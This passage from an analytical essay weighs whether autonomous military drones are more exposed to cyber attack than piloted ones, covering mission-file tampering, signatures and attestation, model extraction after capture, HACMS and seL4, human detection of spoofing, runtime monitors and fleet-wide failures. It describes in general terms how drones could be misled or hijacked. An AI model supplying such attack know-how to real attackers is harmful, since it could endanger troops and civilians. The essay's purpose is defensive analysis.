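An attacker needs to make only small changes to the mission file. Adding 0.01 degrees to a waypoint's latitude moves it about 1.1 km. Raising a detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could make it discard most of the targets it would otherwise report, while lowering the threshold would produce more false detections. A pilot watching the video would probably notice the drone heading for the wrong village, but a vehicle that flies itself has only the file to go by and can follow a false plan even if its software has no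 faults.

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh cite documented cases in which compromised maintenance laptops or counterfeit USB adapters installed backdoors in flight controllers or onboard computers. But much of the research on tampering before launch comes from industrial and other embedded systems, so it doesn't show how often anyone has done this to a military drone.

Digital signatures protect the files. The planning computer calculates a hash of each file, a short value that changes completely if one digit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The vehicle recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. It does not need the secret key, so an enemy who captures the vehicle cannot sign new plans.

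Secure boot applies the same check to the software. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next program before starting it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on.

Attestation lets somebody outside the vehicle check its software and main settings. The vehicle records hashes of both as it starts, and a trusted maintenance tool compares them with the approved values before loading a mission plan or arming the vehicle. Some designs tie these records to a physical unclonable function, which relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so that another device can't pose as the vehicle.

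A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the file can still be wrong. If malware on the planning computer alters a route before an officer signs it, the vehicle will accept the altered route. It will also accept a backdoored recognition model that its owner signed in good faith. An enemy might reinstall an old, validly signed version of the software that has a known flaw, unless the vehicle blocks downgrades.

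The literature that Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh review therefore recommends independent onboard checks as well as signatures. For example, the vehicle could reject any target outside a boundary that a second officer had signed on a different computer. An enemy would then have to compromise both computers.

Autonomy also gives crews more reason to open these channels. An army that retrains its recognition model every month has to install the new version on every vehicle each time. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh warn that a poisoned model update or a stolen cloud credential can compromise a whole fleet even while its radio links work normally.

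### After landing and after capture

A vehicle that returns from a mission can carry an attack back to the computers it connects to. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe malware on a memory card that runs when analysts open the mission files, and compromised ports that a workstation recognizes as a keyboard when a crew member plugs the vehicle in. Crews can guard against this by treating every returning vehicle as an untrusted device, which means connecting it only to dedicated computers, opening its storage in read-only mode and examining the files in an isolated environment. The risk is much the same for both kinds of vehicle, though one-way attack drones avoid it because they don't return.

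If a vehicle crashes or lands in enemy territory, the enemy can copy its keys and logs, modify its software, and install the modified version on identical hardware. If the owner later recovers the vehicle, it may contain a hidden circuit, or code that activates when a crew reconnects it. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh advise owners to cancel a lost vehicle's keys and to attest its software before letting it rejoin the fleet.

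An enemy who captures an autonomous vehicle can also extract its recognition model. YOLOv3, the detector in several of the patch tests, has about 62 million weights, stored in a file of roughly 250 MB. The vehicle has to recognise targets without outside help, so it must carry its model file and any key needed to decrypt it. A remote pilot's judgement can't be extracted from a captured vehicle because the pilot is at the ground station.

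Armies that use many such drones will probably lose some intact. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. If each flew once, and their warheads failed as often as those Jajcay's team used, about 1,000 would have reached Russian positions without exploding.

Encrypting the storage protects the model only as long as the enemy can't recover the key. The owner can keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes extraction slower and more expensive, or load the key before launch into memory that goes blank without power. With the second method, an enemy who finds the drone with a dead battery gets only encrypted data, but if the drone's computer restarts in flight, it loses the key and can't decrypt its recognition software. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues mention emergency procedures that delete sensitive flight data, though a crash may cut the power before the deletion finishes.

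An enemy who captures a working vehicle can copy even a well-protected model by showing it thousands of pictures, recording its outputs and training another model on them, a technique called model extraction. Even a less accurate copy may be good enough for designing adversarial patches, since patterns computed for one detector often work on related ones in digital tests. An army that loses drones by the hundred is safer assuming that the enemy has the model and replacing keys and models often.

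### What official testers have found

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's operational tests "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development (Security Today, *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports*, 2018). In the same report, GAO warned that complexity makes these vulnerabilities worse (Defense Daily, *GAO Warns Of Cyber Security Vulnerabilities In Weapon Systems*). This supports the case against adding software, although GAO was writing about modern weapons in general.

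The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gives newer survivability ratings for 12 systems of all kinds. Six were survivable, two were partly survivable and four were not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had earned the full rating. The apparent improvement could be due to chance because the sample is small. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would be survivable about one time in eight.

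Few cyber test results for uncrewed aircraft are public. DOT&E put its first cyber assessment of the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, in a classified report, and noted that the Navy had fielded several new versions without operational testing. It had too little data to judge the MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft. Some weapons' networks and subsystems were also off limits to testers. Methods for testing AI are even less developed, and DOT&E was holding working groups on how to assess the security of AI systems and what tools its teams would need.

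Staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how deeply and widely the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) can oversee weapons, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. GAO was concerned about delays, but a team still trying to make its basic technology work probably has less time for security too.

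None of these figures separates autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones, so they show that military software is often vulnerable, but not that autonomy makes it more vulnerable.

### A helicopter that resisted its attackers

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the DARPA programme in the case study, tested whether better software design could protect an aircraft that already flew autonomously. In 2013 the programme's red team of professional hackers broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The hackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by engineers who worked on HACMS.

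Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a similar attack on a conventional quadcopter. The hackers got in through a flaw in its camera software, overwrote the keys that protected its control link and flew it back to their own base. The camera software did not need access to those keys, but nothing on the quadcopter blocked that access.

The HACMS engineers separated the programs using seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory and devices. seL4's developers wrote a mathematical specification of its behaviour and a computer-checked proof that the code follows it. Further proofs show that a program can never gain more access than the system's policy allows, or change data that the policy forbids it to change.

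Boeing's engineers moved the helicopter's mission computer onto seL4 in stages. They first ran the old software as a single isolated block, then split it into several blocks with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrote the most important blocks in a safer programming language. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, where the engineers expected it to have flaws. On the quadcopter they used as a simpler model, the design had to guarantee four things:

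- Only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- No other messages reach it.
- The encryption keys do not leak.
- Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence the flight.

The red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the hackers access to the camera block. They had all the code and documentation, and complete control of the Linux system inside the block, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything beyond it. The programme repeated the test in flight. The engineers describe a flight with such attacks in Arizona in February 2017, when the attacks also included a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls, while the engineers describe a fully autonomous flight in which the safety pilot touched nothing.

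HACMS is useful evidence because the Little Bird could fly autonomously both before and after the change. It was an easy target before, but afterward it withstood attackers who had inside help, so the separation between its programs seems to have mattered more than the amount of software on board. But this was only one helicopter, and one team's failure to break in does not prove that nobody could.

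The proofs also have limits. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* assumes strong encryption and leaves out jamming and timing channels, which leak information through how long a program's operations take. The engineers had no proof for the helicopter as a whole, and their argument from the seL4 proofs to the aircraft's security was partly informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the guarantee for HACMS's autopilot covered only malformed messages. An enemy who had taken over the ground station could still send a correctly formed, authenticated command to fly into a hill.

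The engineers claim that this approach can cost less than traditional testing, but seL4 needs a processor that can separate programs in memory. The simple flight controllers on cheap drones often lack this feature, although companion computers usually have it.

### Why the proofs do not cover recognition

A proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do. The developers of seL4 could write one for a kernel, but nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures contain a tank. Researchers can prove something narrower about a neural network *f*. For a particular picture x₀, they can sometimes show that

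f(x) = f(x₀) for every picture x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x₀

This means no change smaller than ε to each pixel will alter the answer. The guarantee covers only one picture and its close variants, but an army would need it for scenes it has never photographed. An adversarial patch also falls outside the guarantee, because it changes some pixels by far more than a small ε.

Isolation also offers less protection when an autonomous vehicle finds its targets by camera, because the camera software has to influence where the vehicle goes. On the HACMS quadcopter, that software could not influence the flight. An attacker who took over the camera block on the Little Bird could at worst send false data to the mission-management program, which checked the data before using it. Such a check can reject an impossible position or a badly formed message, but it is much harder to write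 one that rejects a plausible report of a tank where there is really a truck.

Engineers are now combining verified kernels with more autonomous software. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to self-driving convoy trucks, and Collins Aerospace (2025) described a first integration of seL4 with mission software that includes autonomous behaviours. An attacker who took over the recognition software in such a vehicle could still make it choose the wrong target. But the attacker could not use that software to send the vehicle across a geofence if a separate, verified program enforced the geofence using a position that the recognition software could not alter.

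## Who notices an attack when nobody is flying the vehicle?

Isolating a vehicle's programs limits what an attacker can do after a break-in, but somebody still has to notice the attack. On a remotely piloted vehicle, the pilot may see that something is wrong and take over. Critics of autonomy argue that this safeguard is lost without a pilot.

### What a person can catch

Scharre argues that people have some natural resistance to hacking because they can disregard orders that make no sense. Soldiers who hear a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for an enemy trick. If they receive target coordinates for their own base, they will assume someone made a mistake. An autonomous weapon cannot consider the wider situation in this way.

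Scharre gives an example from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov rejected the false signal using knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system, although no enemy had caused the signal.

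Software can do part of this job. A programmer can write a rule that rejects any target inside a friendly base, and the software will apply it every time, at any hour. But such rules only catch absurd orders that somebody foresaw.

Vignard worries that the owner of a vehicle that is out of contact might not know whether an enemy has compromised it. If a security flaw came to light during a mission, the owner might also be unable to patch the software, recall the vehicle or shut it down. Flaws can stay hidden for a long time. Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, existed for almost two and a half years before anyone discovered it.

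Vignard adds that a longer deployment gives an enemy more time to find and exploit a weakness. This matters more for an underwater vehicle that patrols for months than for a strike drone that its crew can patch before a 20-minute flight. Remote patching is also risky, because a channel that can install new software during a mission is a very valuable target for an enemy to take over.

Even an operator who is watching may not recognise tampering. Vignard points out that machine-learning systems sometimes solve problems in surprising ways, as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that experts called "non-human". Operators who get used to surprising behaviour can no longer treat it as a sign that something is wrong. This is less of a problem for vehicles that follow a planned route, because any unexplained turn is suspicious.

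### What a remote pilot can miss

A remote pilot sees only what the link delivers. If an enemy spoofs the vehicle's satellite navigation, the pilot's map shows the same false position the autopilot is using. The pilot can still compare the map with the video, as long as the video is genuine.

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can tell whether a drone's camera view matches its reported position. The 36 participants supervised several simulated drones and compared the two when asked. They made 641 checks, mostly by comparing road patterns, and were wrong about 17 percent of the time overall. The error rate was 15 percent for checks based on road patterns and about 20 percent for those based on terrain or landmarks. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) concluded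 that joint detection by people and software was viable.

These participants knew when to look, but attention fades when people watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested 32 air force officers supervising an uncrewed ground vehicle with a warning system that was sometimes wrong. The officers were better at dismissing false alarms than at dealing with attacks the system missed. When the system raised a false alarm, 95.3 percent of their responses were highly desirable. When an attack came without a warning, they became suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues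 rated 17.2 percent of those responses as less desirable and another 21.9 percent as over-reliance on the system.

Experience may not reduce this trust in machines. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false distances, headings and speeds in a simulated Cessna. Before the flights, the students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6 on average. The most experienced students were the most confident, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). A pilot in a cockpit can look out of the window or check instruments that don't use GPS, but a remote pilot gets even those readings through the link.

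An enemy could also mislead pilots by corrupting the software that advises them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people decided whether briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing. The task was deliberately confusing and did not imitate real targeting, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to trained crews. But the result suggests that people are a weak check on a corrupted recognition model if they see its answer and are unsure of their own.

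### The Patriot shootdowns

Psychologists call this kind of excessive trust automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses it alongside the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine too soon. The best-documented military example of automation bias involves the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

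On 24 March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile aimed at its radar. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The battery needed its operator's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot. Both of the jet's crew members died. According to Scharre, an Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

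The Army then kept its batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April another battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre counts this as a case with a human in the loop, although the operator apparently did not realise that switching the system to "ready" would make it fire.

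Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. Neither shootdown involved an enemy attack, but they show that an enemy who could create a convincing false track might get a human crew to fire at it.

Scharre also notes that people took back control and stopped the Patriot system once its errors were obvious, whereas a fully autonomous version might have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft. This is a good argument for keeping a way to halt a weapon, but that safeguard works best when the damage is easy to see. People would notice a destroyed jet immediately but might miss a surveillance drone reporting slightly false positions. Halting a distant vehicle also requires a working link.

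Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, argued in a 2026 report that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under time pressure, noting that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for defensive systems that must react faster and waivers for commanders.

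The report cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies tested car drivers, who face a different task. The proposed five seconds also falls within the window that ARI considers too short for real control in the Tornado case. ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum, and it would probably stop only the most obvious mistakes.

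Training may matter more than a few extra seconds. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, is quoted in Breaking Defense as saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defence system. It finds that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training and doctrine can increase or reduce automation bias. The protection a pilot gives therefore varies widely between forces.

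### Checking the sensors against physics

A vehicle can also detect some attacks by itself, by checking whether its sensor readings are physically possible. Many times a second, its software uses a model of how the vehicle moves to predict the next reading from the last known state and the commands to the motors. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual, or innovation.

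For example, a hovering quadcopter that tilts by 5 degrees accelerates sideways at about 0.86 m/s², ignoring air resistance. After two seconds it should have moved

½ × 0.86 × 2² ≈ 1.7 m

If the satellite receiver reports a movement of 8 m, the residual is 6.3 m. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of 1.5 m and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 4.5 m, the software raises an alarm.

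Setting the threshold is difficult. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.27 percent of ordinary readings exceed three standard deviations. At ten independent checks per second, a threshold set there would cause about 97 false alarms an hour. Designers can reduce that number by raising the threshold or requiring several large residuals in a row, but both changes make attacks easier to miss.

An enemy can also keep the residuals small, as in a slow carry-off attack. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much damage such an attack does and how easily the software can detect it.

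Newer monitors allow for attacks that have not set off an alarm. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents one that works out how far an attacker could shift the sensor readings without triggering the detector, given the physical limits on the attack. It then calculates the highest probability that the drone is inside a no-fly zone. In tests with a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, this method underestimated the risk less often than two standard filters did. The tests took place in an indoor-scale arena, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a strike drone crossing 200 km of jammed territory.

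Another approach is to make the controller tolerate false readings. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a drone controller trained to keep flying under sensor attacks. With its GPS readings under attack, it succeeded in 87 percent of runs and never crashed, while HRP, a comparison controller, succeeded in 40 percent and crashed in 50 percent. RARL, another learned controller, also avoided crashes and succeeded in 82 percent, so most of the improvement over HRP did not depend on ARMOR's particular design. ARMOR also did better than both when the false shift in the readings grew slowly. A controller like this can keep a drone in the air without its owner ever learning about the attack.

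### A monitor with a simple fallback

Software too complicated to verify can still fly a vehicle safely if a simpler program is ready to take over. A program called a runtime monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour during the mission and controls when to switch. Before the complicated software carries out an action, the monitor calculates whether the simple program could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the action and the simple program takes control.

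The monitor has to switch early enough. Imagine a drone flying at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. The fallback program can slow it down by 4 m/s every second, so stopping takes

20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 m

If switching takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 m first, so the monitor must act at least 60 m from the boundary. This works only if an attacker can't alter the monitor's own position reading. If that reading is wrong by 100 m, the drone may cross before the monitor reacts.

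Monitors can also check commands, so a vehicle can reject some senseless orders, as Scharre says a human can. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* combines seL4, the microkernel from the HACMS helicopter, with DATUM, a monitor meant to stop attacks that use valid commands. It should work even if an enemy has taken over both the ground station and the drone's network software.

The researchers tested three such attacks in simulation:

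- A command opens the parachute while the drone is climbing.
- A change to a flight setting stays within its permitted range but makes the drone unstable in combination with other settings.
- Extra waypoints remain in memory, so the drone later follows an old route.

DATUM detected all three attacks, but the researchers had written rules for exactly these attacks, so the result is a useful demonstration and not a detection rate. Command checking added only about a quarter of a millisecond to each message and 14 MB of memory use. Isolating the network software added about 32 MB and up to 5.7 milliseconds, which is still far too short a delay for a human pilot to notice.

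Strict rules can also block a good decision. The researchers give the example of a skilled pilot who might deliberately open a parachute outside the normal conditions to avoid a head-on crash. Checks like these can protect a remotely piloted drone just as well as an autonomous one, so an owner can use both a pilot and a monitor.

A safe fallback is harder to define for an armed drone over enemy territory. Returning, landing and loitering can each help an enemy, as they can when the control link drops.

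### Software that responds to an intrusion

Detecting an attack is only useful if something then stops it. A security team can disconnect an infected computer from an office network, but disconnecting one on a vehicle may cause a crash. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of malware that leaks data by blinking a small light. Shutting down the computer that controls the light could stop the leak, but could also stop other parts the vehicle needs to drive.

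Madsen and colleagues, most of them at Norway's defence research establishment, trained software to choose a response. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. Their test vehicle was the THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle that Ukraine uses to evacuate the wounded and clear routes. A Russian research centre had offered a reward to anyone who captured one.

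In the simulation, an attacker who was already inside the vehicle's systems switched parts such as the brake or generator on or off at random. The program could turn a part on, turn it off or do nothing, and a harder version added false headings, noise and routes for it to correct. The rewards were meant to get the vehicle to its destination without unnecessary interference:

| Situation | Reward or penalty |
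|---|---|
| Vehicle driving, program does nothing | +2 per step |
| Vehicle driving, program interferes | −10 added to the 1 point for driving |
| Vehicle stopped, program acts | −1 per step |
| Vehicle stopped, program does nothing | −2 per step |
| Vehicle reaches its destination | +50 |
| Time runs out | −10 |

The trained programs did better than random choices. With a 10 percent chance of attack, they averaged between 1,587 and 1,760 steps on a route 800 steps long, out of a maximum of 1,800. The attacks roughly doubled the journey time even with the defence running.

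Madsen and colleagues then ran the programs on a real THeMIS for two days. The programs responded to the attacks and got the vehicle moving again, but the vehicle kept accelerating and braking abruptly, which would be hard on a wounded passenger. The researchers did not measure how often the real vehicle completed its mission.

The experiment also assumed that another system had already detected each attack correctly. The program repaired the damage but did not remove the attacker, who could switch the same part off again. The results show that a trained program can operate the controls of a real military vehicle, but they do not yet show that it can defend the vehicle.

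Later research no longer assumes perfect detection, but it studies computer networks rather than vehicles. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes an exercise, backed by five allied countries, in which defensive programs work from detection data that includes false alarms and misses some attacks. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested defences on a virtual network with an automated attacker and simulated users. Trained programs defended the network more efficiently than hand-written rules and came closest to the performance of human operators. These programs could isolate a computer without the risk of disabling the steering of a seven-tonne truck.

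### When most alarms are false

False alarms are a bigger problem than a low error rate suggests, because most missions may not come under attack at all. Take a monitor that detects 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other missions, in a force where an enemy attacks one mission in 200. Out of 20,000 missions, the enemy attacks 100, and the monitor detects 95 of those attacks. It also raises 199 false alarms on the remaining 19,900 missions. The chance that an alarm is right is

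95 ÷ (95 + 199) ≈ 32%

If every alarm aborts the mission, the force loses 199 good missions to stop 95 attacks, or about two for each attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the vehicle. If a reusable camera drone turns back, the force loses one flight, whereas a successful attack could destroy or capture the aircraft. The force may lose a cheap one-way drone by aborting its mission, so aborting makes sense mainly when an attack could turn the drone against friendly forces or civilians.

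The same monitor is much more reliable where attacks are common. Reducing false alarms also helps, as does having a person check each alarm against the video. The last row of the table assumes that this person misjudges real and false alarms equally often, at the 17 percent error rate from Elfar and colleagues' experiment.

| Per 20,000 missions | Attacks stopped | Good missions aborted | Share of aborts that were right |
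|---|---|---|---|
| One mission in 200 attacked | 95 of 100 | 199 | 32% |
| One mission in 10 attacked | 1,900 of 2,000 | 180 | 91% |
| One in 200 attacked, 0.1% false alarms | 95 of 100 | 20 | 83% |
| One in 200 attacked, a person checks each alarm | 79 of 100 | 34 | 70% |

The human check saves 165 good missions but lets 16 more attacks through. It also works only if the vehicle can send pictures to someone, so a drone flying with its link off has only the monitor.

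A person who sees mostly false alarms may stop checking properly. A force flying 1,000 missions a day would get about 15 alarms, ten of them false. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Its operators got used to restarting it, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

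An enemy who knows that every alarm aborts the mission can also trigger one on purpose, with a crude false satellite signal that the monitor is certain to detect. A milder response makes this less effective. The vehicle could ignore its satellite receiver for a few minutes and navigate by inertial unit and map, or keep flying but refuse to fire. A false alarm would then usually reduce its accuracy or make it pass up one target, but it could still complete the rest of its mission.

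## Does one successful attack do more damage to an autonomous fleet?

An alarm that makes one drone turn back limits the damage to one mission. The damage is far greater if the same attack works on every drone of that type. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail at once.

Scharre sees the risk of identical mistakes as a key difference between autonomous weapons and weapons with a human in the loop. Two pilots who see the same blurred vehicle may reach different conclusions, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake. Identical machines tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Autonomous weapons could therefore fail less often than human-controlled ones and still cause a worse disaster, such as a whole fleet firing on friendly troops.

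### The same average loss with a different worst case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army sends out 1,000 drones and an enemy has a 2 percent chance of compromising each one. If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

average loss = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The standard deviation measures how much the loss typically differs from the average, so the army will nearly always lose between 10 and 30 drones.

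Now suppose that all 1,000 drones run the same software, and the enemy has a 2 percent chance of knowing a flaw that lets it compromise all of them. The army loses nothing 98 percent of the time and all 1,000 drones 2 percent of the time, so the average loss is still 20.

The army could also divide the fleet among ten independently written versions of the software, with 100 drones on each. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance of breaking each version, the average is again 20 and the standard deviation is 100 × √(10 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

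| 1,000 drones | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing more than 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 20 | 4.4 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| Ten software versions | 20 | 44 | 18% | Less than one in a million |
| One shared flaw | 20 | 140 | 2% | 2% |

An army that needs 600 working drones for its attack should avoid the uniform fleet, whose drones all share one flaw. But if a single hijacked drone would be a catastrophe, that fleet is the safest of the three, because the enemy has only one flaw to find.

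These numbers also illustrate Scharre's point. If better engineering halves the chance of a shared flaw to 1 percent, the average loss falls to 10 drones, half the average for the fleet with independent risks. But the army still has a 1 percent chance of losing all 1,000, which would practically never happen if the drones failed independently.

### Fleets that stopped all at once

The fleet with independent risks is a poor model of real remotely piloted drones because, although their pilots differ, the drones often share radios, firmware, navigation receivers and a satellite service. Even a pilot on board doesn't prevent a shared flaw from disabling several aircraft at once. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

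People's judgements also vary less when they all rely on the same software. The operator in the first Patriot shootdown accepted the computer's identification, and other operators with the same training and display might well have accepted it too.

Jeans (2026) reports in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Internal Navy documents showed that this was one of several test disruptions linked to Starlink. The Navy was developing the boats to operate autonomously, but they still depended on a shared link, and more onboard autonomy might have kept them working.

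A ship that controls many drones can be a similar weak point. In October 2026, the US Navy sent an uncrewed boat to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* then asked what happens to the drones if the enemy sinks the ship controlling them.

Autonomy software caused a similar stoppage in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues into Lattice, software made by the American defence company Anduril. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the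 software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

It is unclear how many boats stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at over a dozen. In the reply summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril mentions "several" and says it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

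No enemy was involved in any of these failures. Scharre and Vignard describe no case of an enemy breaking into a whole fleet of military vehicles through a shared flaw, and neither do the press reports on the 2025 trials. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the victim would want to hide the flaw and the attacker would want to use it again. Russia has thrown many Ukrainian drones off course by interfering with satellite signals, without breaking into the drones' software.

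Hackers carried out an attack of this kind on communications equipment on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. They entered the management network of the KA-SAT satellite service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring but kept generating electricity automatically. Any remotely piloted vehicle that relied on those modems would have lost contact with its pilot.

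### Reaching every vehicle

The shared-flaw example assumes that an enemy who knows the flaw can use it against all 1,000 drones, but the attack has to reach each one. Suppose the attack works by radio, the enemy's transmitter can reach 50 new drones an hour, and the owner needs four hours to notice and ground the rest. The enemy then compromises 200 drones, and the other 800 escape despite having the same flaw.

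How far an attack spreads depends on how it reaches the vehicles. A painted pattern affects only the vehicles whose cameras pick it up, whereas a corrupted software update can affect the whole fleet. Frequent retraining gives an enemy more chances to corrupt an update, although remotely piloted drones need firmware updates too.

Switching off the control link stops an enemy from sending commands through it during a mission, but it doesn't stop malicious code already on board from acting on a set date. Vignard acknowledges that conventional weapons of the same class can also all have the same software flaw, but thinks it might go unnoticed for longer in autonomous ones.

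### Stopping a fleet or turning it on its owner

The boats that idled off California were a hazard to other vessels, but they didn't attack anyone. An enemy who could redirect a fleet would do much more harm than one who could only stop it.

Scharre discussed this difference in an earlier Defense One article, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. A cyber weakness could ground a modern fighter, but an attacker would struggle to take control of it while a pilot was in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted vehicle, the attacker would have to replicate its controls. With a more autonomous vehicle, the attacker would only need to change its high-level orders, and the vehicle would carry them out on its own.

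An enemy who broke into 1,000 remotely piloted drones could crash them all, but would need about 1,000 trained pilots with working links to fly them all into battle at once. An enemy who changed the target list on 1,000 autonomous drones would need no pilots. This difference matters most for large fleets. It seems to be the best reason to expect greater harm from an attack on an autonomous fleet, because it applies even when the remotely piloted drones have just as much software in common.

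But redirecting a fleet is probably harder than stopping it. Many kinds of fault can make a program crash or idle, while few would make it accept a new target list. A separately protected geofence could also keep the drones away from their owner's troops.

Scharre doubts that an army should cut the link just to keep hackers out. Malware can still enter during maintenance, and without a link the owner can't use a software "kill switch" to halt a compromised fleet.

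Whether he is right depends on how much damage the link could prevent. Suppose an owner with a working link would halt a compromised fleet after losing 50 drones, while an owner without one would lose all 1,000. The loss without the link is 20 times greater, so cutting the link reduces expected losses only if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than a factor of 20, for example from 2 percent to below 0.1 percent. That is a lot to expect from closing one entry point. But if the enemy is also jamming the link, the owner can't use it to halt the fleet, and keeping it loses most of its advantage.

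An attack on one vehicle can take a whole fleet out of use. Vignard notes that if a weapon attacked its own side, its owner might ground the entire class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an enemy. An owner with 1,000 drones running the same version of the software would ground all of them. Using ten versions might reduce that number to 100, but only after the owner had established that the fault was confined to one version.

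### Varied or uniform software

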